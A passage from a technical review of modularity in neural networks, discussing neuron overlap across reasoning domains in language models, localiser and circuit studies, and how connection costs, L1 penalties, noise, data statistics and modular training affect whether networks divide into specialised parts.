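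The second reply is more convincing. Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures that range from shared words to the meaning of whole sentences. The best of these clusterings matched the four domains with an index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for clustering by neuron overlap. In regressions that controlled for prompt similarity, belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap with all four measures, but the effect was only 0.14 with the measure of sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three. Similar meaning probably explains a good part of the overlap, but not all of it.

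These measures compare prompts and ignore answers, so they don't rule out that tasks in the same domain share neurons because their answers take the same form. Attribution patching measures the preference between two possible answers at the position just before the answer, so it should pick up neurons that help produce a particular kind of answer. All the arithmetic tasks end in numbers. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template with two worked examples and end in a one-word label such as "floats". Tasks from different domains with the same possible answers, such as yes and no, would help separate the reasoning from the form of the answer.

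### Units that respond to language

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read strings of non-words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this method, called a localiser, to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words and picked the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences.

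Setting these units to zero badly damaged the language abilities of all ten models tested. Mistral-7B then continued "The quick brown fox" with variations on "foxfool", but still gave the familiar ending when the same number of random units were removed instead. The units clearly matter for language, but this doesn't make them a language module. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them can't understand its input, so it can't do any task posed in words.

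Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle raise a more serious problem in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). Some neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activation is likely to pick these neurons, and disturbing them can ruin a model's general performance. Random units are a weak control because a random 1% will contain few of these neurons.

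The language neurons that Han and colleagues found behave very differently, since disrupting them lowers scores in other domains by only half a point. The two methods select different units. Comparing sentences with non-words finds units that respond to sentences of any kind, which a model may need for every task. Attribution patching gives no weight to a neuron that responds equally to both prompts, so it finds neurons involved in specific choices, such as "is" or "are".

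AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for reasoning units by comparing hard with easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Ablating these units had the expected effect on reasoning in three of ten models and on social tasks in four of ten.

A follow-up on a wider range of models was negative. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models and five that also process images. Removing the most responsive units did no more damage overall than removing random ones, and on a mathematics benchmark, removing the least responsive units did more damage. Removing the arithmetic units harmed social reasoning more than removing the social units did. The localiser may have missed specialised units that do exist, since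 it had only ten stories of each kind to find the social units. But social reasoning was also the weakest case for Han and colleagues, who used a different method.

Judging by Han and colleagues' short descriptions, two 2026 papers by AlKhamissi and other collaborators leave the question open. One found neurons that respond to different forms of reasoning but did not test whether the sets for different forms overlap or what happens without them. The other used a model trained with brain-inspired experts, so it cannot show whether such a division appears by itself.

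### Circuits for grammar and circuits for facts

In five models with two to eight billion parameters, Hanna and colleagues compared five tasks on grammar and word meaning with five that need facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation, such as which object is in which box. For each task, they searched for a small circuit of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers. The circuit had to preserve at least 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carried values from an altered prompt. Han and colleagues, by contrast, did not test whether their top neurons are enough to do a task.

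The circuits overlapped little, whichever tasks they came from. The median intersection over union was 0.15 between two grammar tasks, 0.11 between two of the other tasks, and 0.11 between a grammar task and one of the others. A grammar module should have made the overlap between grammar tasks much higher. Tasks without real language, such as sums and repeating random symbols, had similarly low overlap with the grammar tasks (0.09 on average).

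Hanna and colleagues found more sign of a division when they ran one task's circuit on another task. They scored the results on a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance and 0 is its performance when every connection carries altered values. The median score was 0.11 between grammar tasks and 0.14 between the other tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 when a circuit from one group was run on a task from the other, depending on the direction. Clustering the tasks by these scores put the grammar tasks together, whether the circuits consisted of connections, whole components or single neurons.

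Hanna and colleagues give this test more weight than overlap because a circuit's performance depends most on its most important connections. It also fits the way the separation found by Han and colleagues fades as less important neurons enter the comparison. Still, a circuit that achieves about a tenth of the model's performance on another grammar task is a long way from a shared grammar module. (Saha and colleagues found largely separate directions for syntax and meaning in GPT-2 XL, but did not test what happens without them.)

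Every circuit also included all the feed-forward layers. This doesn't conflict with the results on neurons, because two tasks can use all the same layers but share few of the most important neurons. Whether a model counts as modular therefore depends on the size of the parts being compared.

### Do neurons group into experts?

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, asked whether neurons with similar functions gather in the same groups. They tested 576 narrow functions, such as telling apart two senses of a word or recognising true statements of a certain kind, and measured how well each neuron's activation predicted the right answer. In trained models, the sets of neurons that predicted best overlapped more for functions of the same type than for functions of different types. In models with random weights, the overlap was only about 1% for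 both. Some neurons, however, predicted well for several types of function.

One of the two models, Switch Transformer, was built with 16 experts in some of its layers. The other, T5, has none, so Zhang and colleagues divided the neurons in each layer into 16 experts after training, without changing the model. In both models, the neurons for a function were concentrated in certain experts. Disturbing the 3% of experts most relevant to a function reduced performance to near guessing, and did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually selected neurons.

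How strongly a function's neurons are concentrated in particular experts depends on the function. In Switch Transformer, Zhang and colleagues tested whether experts contained more of a function's neurons than expected by chance. For language tasks such as judging sentiment, the test was positive in 22% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they divided the same neurons at random. For word senses, the figures were 35% and 23%, so the division into experts accounts for much less of the concentration.

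A newer test of a much larger model is less favourable to modularity. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) examines Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and uses eight of its 128 experts at a time, plus one that is always active. The researchers decided in advance which experts to count as a group, then switched experts off to test them. They report that the apparent modularity "mostly dissolves". Evidence that experts receive different kinds of text therefore does not show that the model needs them for different functions.

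### Overlap before learning

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, used attribution patching to see when overlap arises. They trained a 410-million-parameter model from random weights and measured the overlap at every step. For each of 14 tasks based on those of Han and colleagues, they took the top 1% of neurons (983). They defined overlap as the share of these neurons that two tasks have in common, so their figures are not directly comparable with the percentages above.

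Two of the tasks are nearly identical. In one, the model has to choose between "boy" and "boys" after "that" or "those", and in the other it makes the same choice for irregular nouns such as "axis" and "axes". Before training, the two tasks already had an overlap of 0.153, compared with 0.01 by chance. Li and Li argue that chance is too low a baseline, because similar prompts make some overlap likely, and instead use 0.042, taken from less closely matched pairs of tasks. The overlap before training was 3.6 times this higher baseline.

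A third task puts an adjective before the noun, as in "this bad dish" and "these bad dishes". It is almost as similar to the other two, yet its overlap with them was below 0.03. The position of the changed word may explain the low overlap. In the first two tasks, the word just before the answer changes from "that" to "those", so even an untrained network receives the same change in input in both tasks. In the third, the last word is "bad" in both versions. The first feed-forward layer in this type of model receives only the current word, so its neurons should respond identically to both versions. Li and Li did find that these neurons had an attribution of exactly zero in the third task, whereas the other two tasks had about 40% of their top neurons in that layer. They leave the cause open, however, because inserting a random word after "that" or "those" did not have the same effect as inserting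 an adjective.

During training, the overlap between the two matching tasks rose in two jumps, by 0.067 at step 19 and by 0.154 at step 80, and ended between 0.53 and 0.61. A second run had similar jumps around steps 24 and 75. The set of shared neurons kept changing. Of the 2,303 neurons that both tasks shared at some point, only 165 were shared at both step 24 and step 80, while 1,124 joined or left the set at least three times. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that over a full training run, the functions of experts had largely settled after about 15% of training, but those of single neurons only after about 75%.

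Only language, the one domain where the model was clearly improving, departed from the baseline for long. Physical reasoning tasks overlapped about as much with other domains as with each other at 81 of the first 85 steps, apart from a brief increase in overlap between two of them.

These results come from two runs of one small model, very early in training. The runs differ in numerical precision and possibly in other settings. The paper refers to four domains, but its 14 tasks cover only language, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Only one domain was being learned, so the evidence linking learning to overlap comes from very few cases.

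Even so, because some overlap appears at random weights, part of the 12.9% that Han and colleagues reported may come from the prompts and the method. They did not run their six models with random weights to measure how much. The form of the answer may also matter, since changing the answer word replaced about 85% of a task's top neurons in Li and Li's tests with artificial prompts. But the overlap more than tripled during training, and only in the domain being learned. This supports the claim that much of the structure in trained models depends on learning and not just on the prompts.

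The two papers disagree about the cause. Han and colleagues suggest that models separate different kinds of reasoning because they would otherwise interfere with each other, since training can pull a neuron that serves two functions in two directions. They add that saving energy, a common explanation for specialisation in the brain, can't be necessary for it, because nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons. Li and Li reply that interference can't have caused a pattern that exists before training. This is true of the initial overlap, but most of the overlap developed during training, when interference could have shaped it.

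However, the measurements mainly show increasing overlap between two similar tasks, whereas the interference explanation predicts decreasing overlap between different domains. In one analysis, the overlap between grammar and physical reasoning instead rose from 0.06 to 0.18 (intersection over union). A proper test would have to follow a model long enough for it to learn several kinds of reasoning.

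## What makes modules form during training

Besides interference between tasks, proposed causes of modules include changing goals, penalties on connections, noise and limited capacity. Researchers have tested these mainly in small networks, where they can add one condition at a time and see whether modules appear, without specifying in advance which modules should form. Ordinary training lacks some of these conditions, so a condition that produces modules in an experiment may not be what produces them in ordinary networks.

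### Goals that change but share parts

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules evolve when goals change over time but keep the same subproblems. A common test uses an artificial retina with eight pixels. At one stage the network must report whether the left and right halves both contain an object, and at another whether either does.

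Suppose one neuron outputs 1 when it detects an object on the left, another does the same for the right, and a final neuron adds the two outputs. If the final neuron responds only to sums above 1.5, it responds only when both objects are present. Lowering that threshold to 0.5 makes it respond when either is present. A network with separate detectors can switch between these goals by changing one number, while a network that mixes information from the two sides may have to change many weights. If the goal switches often, evolution favours networks that adapt quickly.

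Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, report that in simulations, networks evolved modules when the goals varied in this way but not when the goal stayed fixed. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, built a model simple enough to solve mathematically, which suggests why varying goals can speed up evolution. Clune and colleagues doubt that varying goals explain most modules in nature, because it is unclear how many environments change in this way, or often enough.

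The same doubt applies to neural networks. A language model learns from text on many subjects, but its training objective, predicting the next word, stays the same throughout its main training, so ordinary training contains little of this pressure.

### The cost of connections

Modular networks need fewer connections, so a penalty on connections could produce modularity even when the goal never changes. Clune and colleagues tested this explanation by evolving networks on the "both" version of the retina task for 25,000 generations. In half of the 100 runs, selection rewarded only accuracy. In the other half, it also favoured short connections, though connection length affected selection only a quarter of the time.

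| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Separate neurons that solve each half perfectly | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

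The rise in Q is the weakest of these results, since sparse random graphs can also have a high Q. Clune and colleagues found that random networks with lower connection costs tended to be more modular, regardless of how well they performed. A connection cost also raised Q on a task that has no separate parts. The split between left and right is better evidence because it matches the structure of the task. The split could have arisen because the inputs on each side sit close together, but networks with randomly placed inputs still reached a Q of 0.35, and results were similar when the cost was based on the number of connections instead of their length.

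Clune and colleagues also looked for the most accurate network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks with perfect accuracy at every level of modularity, so selection for accuracy alone does not favor modules. However, the perfectly accurate networks with the lowest connection costs were generally modular.

Evolution changes weights at random, whereas gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so the result might not carry over. Clune and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a penalty on connection length made trained networks more modular, but other researchers could not replicate this with different learning algorithms.

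Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, returned to the idea with modern training methods. The neurons in an ordinary layer have no positions, and swapping two of them along with their weights changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties. Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT) gives each neuron a position and adds this penalty to the loss:

λ Σ d|w|, where d = A × (sideways distance) + y

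Here w is a connection's weight, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and y is the distance between layers. BIMT penalises offsets in a similar way. With A = 2, y = 0.1 and layers one unit wide, the penalty per unit of weight is 0.1 for a connection straight ahead and 2.1 for one across the whole layer. Setting A to zero gives ordinary L1 regularisation. Because gradient descent cannot move a neuron that starts in the wrong place, BIMT also swaps important neurons at intervals if this shortens the connections.

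On a task with two outputs that depend on different inputs, BIMT produced two separate networks. Performance usually dropped only slightly. Accuracy on MNIST, for example, fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. However, the error on two of the three formula-fitting tasks rose about eightfold and elevenfold, from very low levels.

Parts that were wired separately did not always function separately. In a network trained to add numbers modulo 59 (keeping the remainder after division by 59), BIMT produced three visibly distinct branches, but the network needed all of them. Removing any one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the branches to voters in a majority vote, but a majority vote among three should still give the right answer after losing one voter.

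Liu and colleagues judged modularity mostly by looking at diagrams of the connections. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how well small circuits extracted from MNIST networks reproduce the whole network's outputs. On pairs of digits that differ by a closed loop, such as 3 and 8, the average discrepancy was 8.9 for networks without regularisation, 2.3 with L1 and 1.3 with brain-inspired modular training (BIMT). On pairs that differ by a straight line, it was 7.1, 1.4 and 1.3. Most of the improvement therefore comes from L1, and BIMT's use of neuron position adds a clear benefit only on the closed-loop pairs. BIMT's neuron swapping also raised memory use during training to about 1.5 times that of the other methods.

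BIMT may be more useful for recurrent networks. *Growing Brains* reports that when these networks were trained with BIMT on tasks built from shared subtasks, neurons with similar functions became neighbours and connected to each other. Structural and functional modules can therefore form together, although Béna and Goodman showed that one does not guarantee the other. Ordinary training does not penalize long connections, so this mechanism cannot explain modules in standard networks.

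### Why L1 removes weights and L2 shrinks them

A penalty can make connections expensive without giving neurons positions, but its form matters. Take a weight w that would settle at the value a without any penalty, and suppose the loss rises by ½(w − a)² as the weight moves away from a. L1 adds λ|w| and L2 adds ½λw². With λ = 0.1, the weight settles at these values:

| Value without a penalty | With L1 | With L2 |
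|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.909 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 |

An L1 penalty pushes a weight toward zero with the same force, λ, however small the weight becomes. If the gradient of the loss pushes back with less force than that, the weight reaches zero. An L2 penalty pushes with force λw, which fades as the weight shrinks, so a slightly useful weight gets smaller but never reaches zero. So L1, unlike L2, removes a connection between two modules if the connection helps only slightly.

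Shi and colleagues tested both penalties on their arithmetic networks, which had three middle layers of 300 ReLU neurons and computed a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from two seven-bit binary numbers. To score specialisation, Shi and colleagues removed each weight in turn and measured how much each of the five results changed. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of a weight's effect that fall on each result, its score is

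(Σ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight that affects only one result scores 1, and one that affects all five equally scores 0. An even split between two results gives 0.375. A layer's score is the average of these values, with important weights counting more. A weight's effect on a result counts only if the weight is in the top quarter for that result.

Without a penalty, the first two sets of weights leading into the middle layers scored 0.28 and 0.38, about as low as the deepest set, so important weights typically served two or more results. An L1 penalty of strength 1 raised the second and third scores to 0.44 and 0.48. The deepest layer reached 0.88 at strength 5, and doubling the penalty brought no further gain. The first set stayed much less specialised throughout. An L2 penalty of strength 5 gave lower scores than L1 in the deeper layers, and the subnetworks extracted for each result were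 larger and less accurate.

The specialisation also took time to develop. At strength 5, the deepest layer's score was only 0.52 after 1,000 of the 5,000 passes through the data. Shi and colleagues suggest that L1 can select the right weights only when useful and useless signals are not too strongly correlated, and that each layer makes the signals easier to tell apart. Their proof covers a linear approximation of the network, so this is only a possible explanation of the pattern.

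The score measures how far a weight serves one result, not how strongly different parts interact. A second experiment comes closer to testing whether the parts can work separately. Shi and colleagues extracted the subnetworks for addition and multiplication, fed the output of the first into the second, and obtained a(a + b) without any retraining. With L1 penalties of strength 5 and 10, the combined subnetworks matched or beat the original network's accuracy on a(a + b). This also worked without a penalty, but the subnetworks were much larger. The experiment shows that the parts can be reused, but it doesn't show whether the network reuses them itself, because the researchers rounded the intermediate result and fed it back in through the normal inputs.

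### Sparse language models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, imposed sparsity directly instead of using a penalty. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The number of nonzero weights fell gradually during training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each step of the computation.

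To test whether this made the models easier to divide, the researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well overall. Removing a circuit from the sparse model also severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

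Gao and colleagues also have good evidence that one circuit reflects how the intact model works. The circuit detects nested lists by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. This average is weaker in long lists, so the circuit should fail on them. The whole model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Small circuits are still not isolated modules. The four main components of the circuit for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine. The other 32 can serve other purposes, and some of the components respond to other things in ordinary code. Even so, 41 connections are few enough to examine individually. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained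 one at a time, unlike the weights of dense models.

In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Because sparse models are so inefficient to train and run, they expect that these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Ordinary large models are trained with weight decay, which works like an L2 penalty and so does not remove connections.

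### Noise that grows with activity

Noise during training can also push networks toward modularity. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, networks learned four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output, while random noise disturbed every neuron. The networks separated the four inputs when the noise grew with a neuron's activation, but stayed non-modular when the noise was additive, meaning that its size didn't depend on the activation.

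The reason lies in the extra error that the noise causes. If a neuron has activation h and outgoing weights w, its noise adds an average squared error of

σ² |h|^α Σ w²

to the next layer. Here σ sets the strength of the noise, and α is 0 for additive noise, 1 for noise like that of biological neurons (Poisson noise) and 2 for multiplicative noise. When α is 0, the activation drops out and only the squared weights remain. Additive noise is then equivalent to L2 regularisation, which does not distinguish separate neurons from a rotated mixture of them.

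A small case shows how the other kinds of noise break the tie. Let x₁ and x₂ each be −1 or 1, independently and equally often, and let two ReLU neurons carry them. Separate neurons hold x₁ + 1 and x₂ + 1. Mixed neurons hold (x₁ + x₂)/√2 + √2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 + √2, with the larger offset keeping them from going negative. Both versions allow the next layer to recover the variables with equally large weights. The average extra error, in units of σ², is:

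| Noise | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson | 2 | 2.8 |
| Multiplicative | 4 | 6 |

The advantage of separate neurons comes entirely from their smaller offsets. This fits the finding that linear networks without offsets stayed mixed even under multiplicative noise. Adding the error formula to the loss as a penalty, without noise, also produced modules. The penalty worked less well with tanh and sigmoid neurons, whose outputs level off at large inputs.

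Dropout is similar to multiplicative noise. If a neuron with activation h has a 5% chance of being set to zero, its average squared disturbance is 0.05h², which also grows with the activation. The study found that dropout did produce modular connections. This may explain the surprising increase in clustering that Filan and colleagues saw with dropout.

The noise study's results for L1 seem to conflict with those of Shi and colleagues. In a linear network with 32 middle neurons that had to copy four inputs, L1 gave sparse weights that the noise study classes as non-modular. But the copying solution with the smallest L1 penalty uses one neuron for each input and leaves the other 28 inactive, forming four separate paths. Either training did not reach this solution, or the method for detecting modules, which is designed for networks in which all 32 neurons fall into groups, does not suit networks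 with inactive neurons. The study also reports that the extreme sparsity of L1 makes its measurements unstable in deeper networks. I therefore don't consider this result strong evidence against L1.

Modules formed only with enough training examples, and the number needed grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a network needs examples that lie close together and differ in that input. If ten values are enough to cover one input, covering four inputs at the same density takes about 10,000 combinations. Stronger noise gave cleaner modules, but too much of it raised the error on new data.

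### Which combinations of values occur

In the small example, mixing is expensive because both variables can be at their lowest together. Dorrell and colleagues derive the exact condition for a linear network that must reproduce its inputs perfectly, keep its activations non-negative, and use as little activity and weight as possible. For two variables s₁ and s₂ with an average of zero, the best network has separate neurons if, for all non-zero weights a and b,

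(min(as₁ + bs₂))² + 2ab⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (a min s₁)² + (b min s₂)²

Here min is the lowest value in the data and ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average product of the variables. The formula assumes that each variable extends at least as far above zero as below it, which can be ensured by flipping the variable's sign if necessary. The left side is the squared offset of a mixed neuron, adjusted for correlation, and the right side is the sum of the squared offsets of two separate neurons.

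Suppose again that both variables are −1 or 1 equally often, but now agree 95% of the time, for a correlation of 0.9. All four combinations still occur, so the lowest value of as₁ + bs₂ is −(|a| + |b|), and the condition simplifies to |ab| + 0.9ab > 0. This is true for any non-zero a and b, so separate neurons are the best solution despite the strong correlation.

Missing combinations have a much larger effect. If the variables are uncorrelated and each goes down to −1, setting a = b = 1 makes the right side 2. Mixing is then favored whenever the lowest sum in the data is above −√2 (about −1.41). The outcome therefore depends on the range of combinations, not on whether the variables are statistically independent.

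Dorrell and colleagues found the same tendency in nonlinear networks. One network received an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and where in that region it was. Its neurons became much more mixed when extreme combinations of the two answers were left out than when the answers were correlated but every combination still occurred. In another experiment, a network tracked its own position and its displacement from a reward in a series of rooms. Its neurons stayed separate as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, and became mixed only when the rewards were in fixed places in every room.

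The theory gives very rare combinations too much influence, because it requires perfect reproduction of every input. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors, the best networks ignored combinations that almost never occurred.

Ordinary training with ReLU neurons and weight decay meets two of the theory's conditions, but the third, a penalty on activity, is the one that favors modules. Most training does not penalize activity directly, though dropout has a related effect. In the network that located bright pixels, modules did not form without the added constraints.

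### Different tasks and limited capacity

The tasks themselves can also favour modules, if features that help with one are poor for another. *A tale of two lexica* describes an experiment by Dobs and colleagues (2022), who trained two networks of the same design, one to recognise faces and the other to recognise objects. Each did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it. A single network that has to do both could therefore benefit from keeping some features separate. But comparing two separate networks cannot show that one network would divide itself, and the amount of separation could depend on how many neurons it has.

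*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that recurrent networks became more modular when they learned several tasks, whether together or incrementally, than when they learned one. According to Shi and colleagues, the work also links modularity to the network's capacity and to how its connections grow.

Limited capacity should favour modules when it discourages duplication. Béna and Goodman found that their groups specialised mainly when resources were scarce. In their digit task, it is wasteful for both groups to recognise both digits, but a network with plenty of neurons can do so anyway. When there is too little room to keep functions apart, scarcity should instead oppose modules, because it can make functions share neurons, as in superposition.

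Tasks sometimes interfere with each other, but they do not always compete for the network's weights. When Shi and colleagues counted one of the five arithmetic results five times as heavily in the loss, emphasising ab or a(a + b) improved accuracy on all five. Emphasising a² or b² improved that result but harmed the others on average, and emphasising a + b lowered accuracy even on addition. The subnetworks for the other results did not simply shrink to make room for the emphasised one.

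Varied tasks are a normal part of training large models, while a penalty on distance is not. A language model has to learn grammar, arithmetic and much else, so task demands are a plausible cause of the separation that Han and colleagues found. The evidence for this mechanism still comes mostly from much smaller networks.

### Gradient descent, the penalty or the data

Gradient descent without any added penalty seems to push networks only weakly towards modules. Filan and colleagues found that fully connected networks trained this way were slightly more clusterable than their shuffled copies, even after memorising random labels. But Shi and colleagues' unpenalised networks shared most of their important weights among tasks, and the noiseless networks in the noise study mixed four unrelated functions. These results are compatible, because the clustering was slight and the later experiments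 tested for much cleaner separation.

The rule for changing the weights may still matter. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* that networks evolved by adding random numbers to their connection strengths usually became neither sparse nor modular. Gradient descent also adds to each weight, but in a direction set by the loss, so the finding may not apply to it.

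The effects of the penalty and the data are easier to demonstrate, but they depend on each other. In Dorrell and colleagues' theory, the same activity penalty favours separate neurons for one dataset and mixed neurons for another, and without the penalty the data favour neither. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of modularity comes from each.

This does not fully explain large language models. Their training normally includes neither L1 nor a cost for active neurons, yet different kinds of reasoning rely on partly different neurons. The variety of the data could be responsible, perhaps together with weight decay, or gradient descent could have a stronger bias towards modularity in large networks than in small ones. Gradient descent might also tend to find weakly coupled solutions because more settings of the parameters produce them. Most of the experiments here cannot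 separate these possibilities, because they change the penalty or the task but always use gradient descent. A direct test would compare networks found by gradient descent with a random sample of networks that fit the same data equally well.

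## Training networks to have modules

Researchers can also decide in advance how a network should divide, then train it to divide that way. This may make the network easier to analyse. If the network is also as accurate as an ordinary one, then modular solutions were available and ordinary training didn't reach them. Ablation can show whether the separately wired parts also do separate jobs.

### Making a network easy to cut

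Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks with an extra loss term that penalised the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian. The lower the kth eigenvalue, the easier the network is to divide into k groups. They used the eigenvalues instead of the n-cut, a direct measure of how hard the network is to divide, because the eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights. The n-cut depends on an all-or-nothing assignment of neurons to groups, which makes it hard to optimise with gradient descent.

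Each eigenvalue λ comes with a number fᵢ for every neuron. Strengthening the line between neurons i and j slightly changes λ in proportion to

(fᵢ − fⱼ)² − λ(fᵢ² + fⱼ²)

Suppose the neurons on one side of the easiest cut have the number 1, those on the other side have −1, and λ is 0.1. For a connection across the cut, the expression equals 4 − 0.2 = 3.8, so strengthening the connection raises λ. For a connection within one side, it equals −0.2, so strengthening the connection lowers λ slightly. The penalty therefore mainly weakens the connections that cross the cut.

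The test used small networks (three middle layers of 64 neurons) and digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels because computing eigenvalues was slow. Filan and colleagues say most of the slowness came from a coding problem they noticed too late. They penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Training | n-cut | Shuffled | Runs below all shuffles | Accuracy on new images |
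|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2/10 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4/10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1/10 | 95.9% |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7/10 | 89.6% |

The penalty raised the error rate of the pruned networks from 6.6% to 10.4%, so Filan and colleagues' description of the loss of accuracy as small is true only without pruning. Without pruning, the shuffled copies scored lower than the trained networks, so the penalty seems to have worked more by changing the sizes of the weights than by arranging them into groups.

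### A modular starting point

Their second method changes only the starting weights. It randomly gives each neuron in the middle layers one of ten tags, then multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. The average size of the weights stays the same, but connections between neurons with the same tag now make up about 46% of the connection weight between middle layers, up from 10%.

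This worked better than the penalty. After pruning, the average n-cut on MNIST was 5.75, compared with 8.88 with ordinary initialization, so about 48% of the average group's weight connected it to other groups, instead of 74%. On Fashion-MNIST the average n-cut was 6.27 instead of 8.69. Every run had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, and accuracy stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of that of ordinary networks. Pruning probably helped because it removes the smallest weights, and the weights between tags started out small.

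These solutions therefore have nearly the same loss. Training doesn't reach the more modular ones by itself, but a network that starts near one stays near it during training.

In convolutional networks, the modular start had little effect. But Filan and colleagues used a weaker version there, with only about 28% of the weight within tags, so the comparison between the two kinds of network isn't quite fair. They examined only the weights of all these networks, so it isn't known whether the groups took on different functions.

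### Rewarding weight inside fixed clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a simpler measure for a single layer. They divide the neurons on each side of the layer's weight matrix into k clusters, pair the clusters up, and compute

C = (sum of w² within clusters) / (sum of w² over all connections)

C is 1 if no connection crosses between clusters. For k equal-sized clusters, random weights give a C of about 1/k. In the small copying networks, each layer has a C of 1 when the paths are separate, 0.5 when they are fully mixed and 0.995 when they are weakly connected. The n-cut of the weakly connected network shows that about 5% of each group's weight leaves the group, but this coupling barely lowers C because C uses squared weights.

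With two clusters, an ordinary image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 scored about 0.60, and so did Pythia-70m, a small language model. With four, six or eight clusters, Pythia scored slightly below 1/k, where k is the number of clusters, even though a clustering algorithm had picked them. The 0.60 may not indicate structure either, since random weights would also score 0.60 if the two clusters had 72% and 28% of the neurons. These results support the conclusion that ordinary networks are highly enmeshed.

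To change this, Golechha and colleagues subtract λC from the loss, which rewards weight inside the clusters. They form the clusters by arbitrarily dividing the neurons into equal blocks. Starting from clusters found by an algorithm gave slightly higher scores at first, but the advantage disappeared during training.

After two passes of further training, Pythia's score rose from 0.60 to 0.98 with two clusters and from 0.24 to 0.97 with four. These scores exaggerate the separation. With four clusters, three quarters of the possible connections are between clusters. If the weights on those connections differ from the weights within clusters only in scale, a score of 0.97 means that they are about a ninth as large but still make up about a quarter of the total absolute weight.

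In a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, the reward made every component completely clusterable, and the model still solved the task. It represented the numbers much as an ordinary model does, so it probably used the same algorithm. This suggests that a network can sometimes be divided into modules without changing how it computes the answer.

### Smaller circuits, but not more specialised ones

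It is less clear whether the imposed clusters do different things, and the claim changed between versions of the work. An earlier workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), reported that the clusters learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for CIFAR-10 classes. The abstract of the February 2025 version repeated this. The third version, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reports that the clusters form smaller circuits but show no increase in task specialisation.

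The earlier claim rested on ablations of a CIFAR-10 network with four clusters. One cluster could recognise trucks with the other three switched off, and removing it badly damaged truck recognition. But any block of neurons is likely to matter more for some classes than for others, so these results need to be compared with ablations of arbitrary blocks in an ordinary network.

The language model results also look more like duplication than specialisation. Golechha and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on Wikipedia text, with and without the reward, then tested each model with only one of its four clusters switched on at a time. About 30% of the ordinary model's correct predictions needed more than one cluster, compared with about 1% of the modular model's. The modular model could often make the same prediction with any one of three clusters. Either those clusters do similar work or the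 prediction depends little on any of them.

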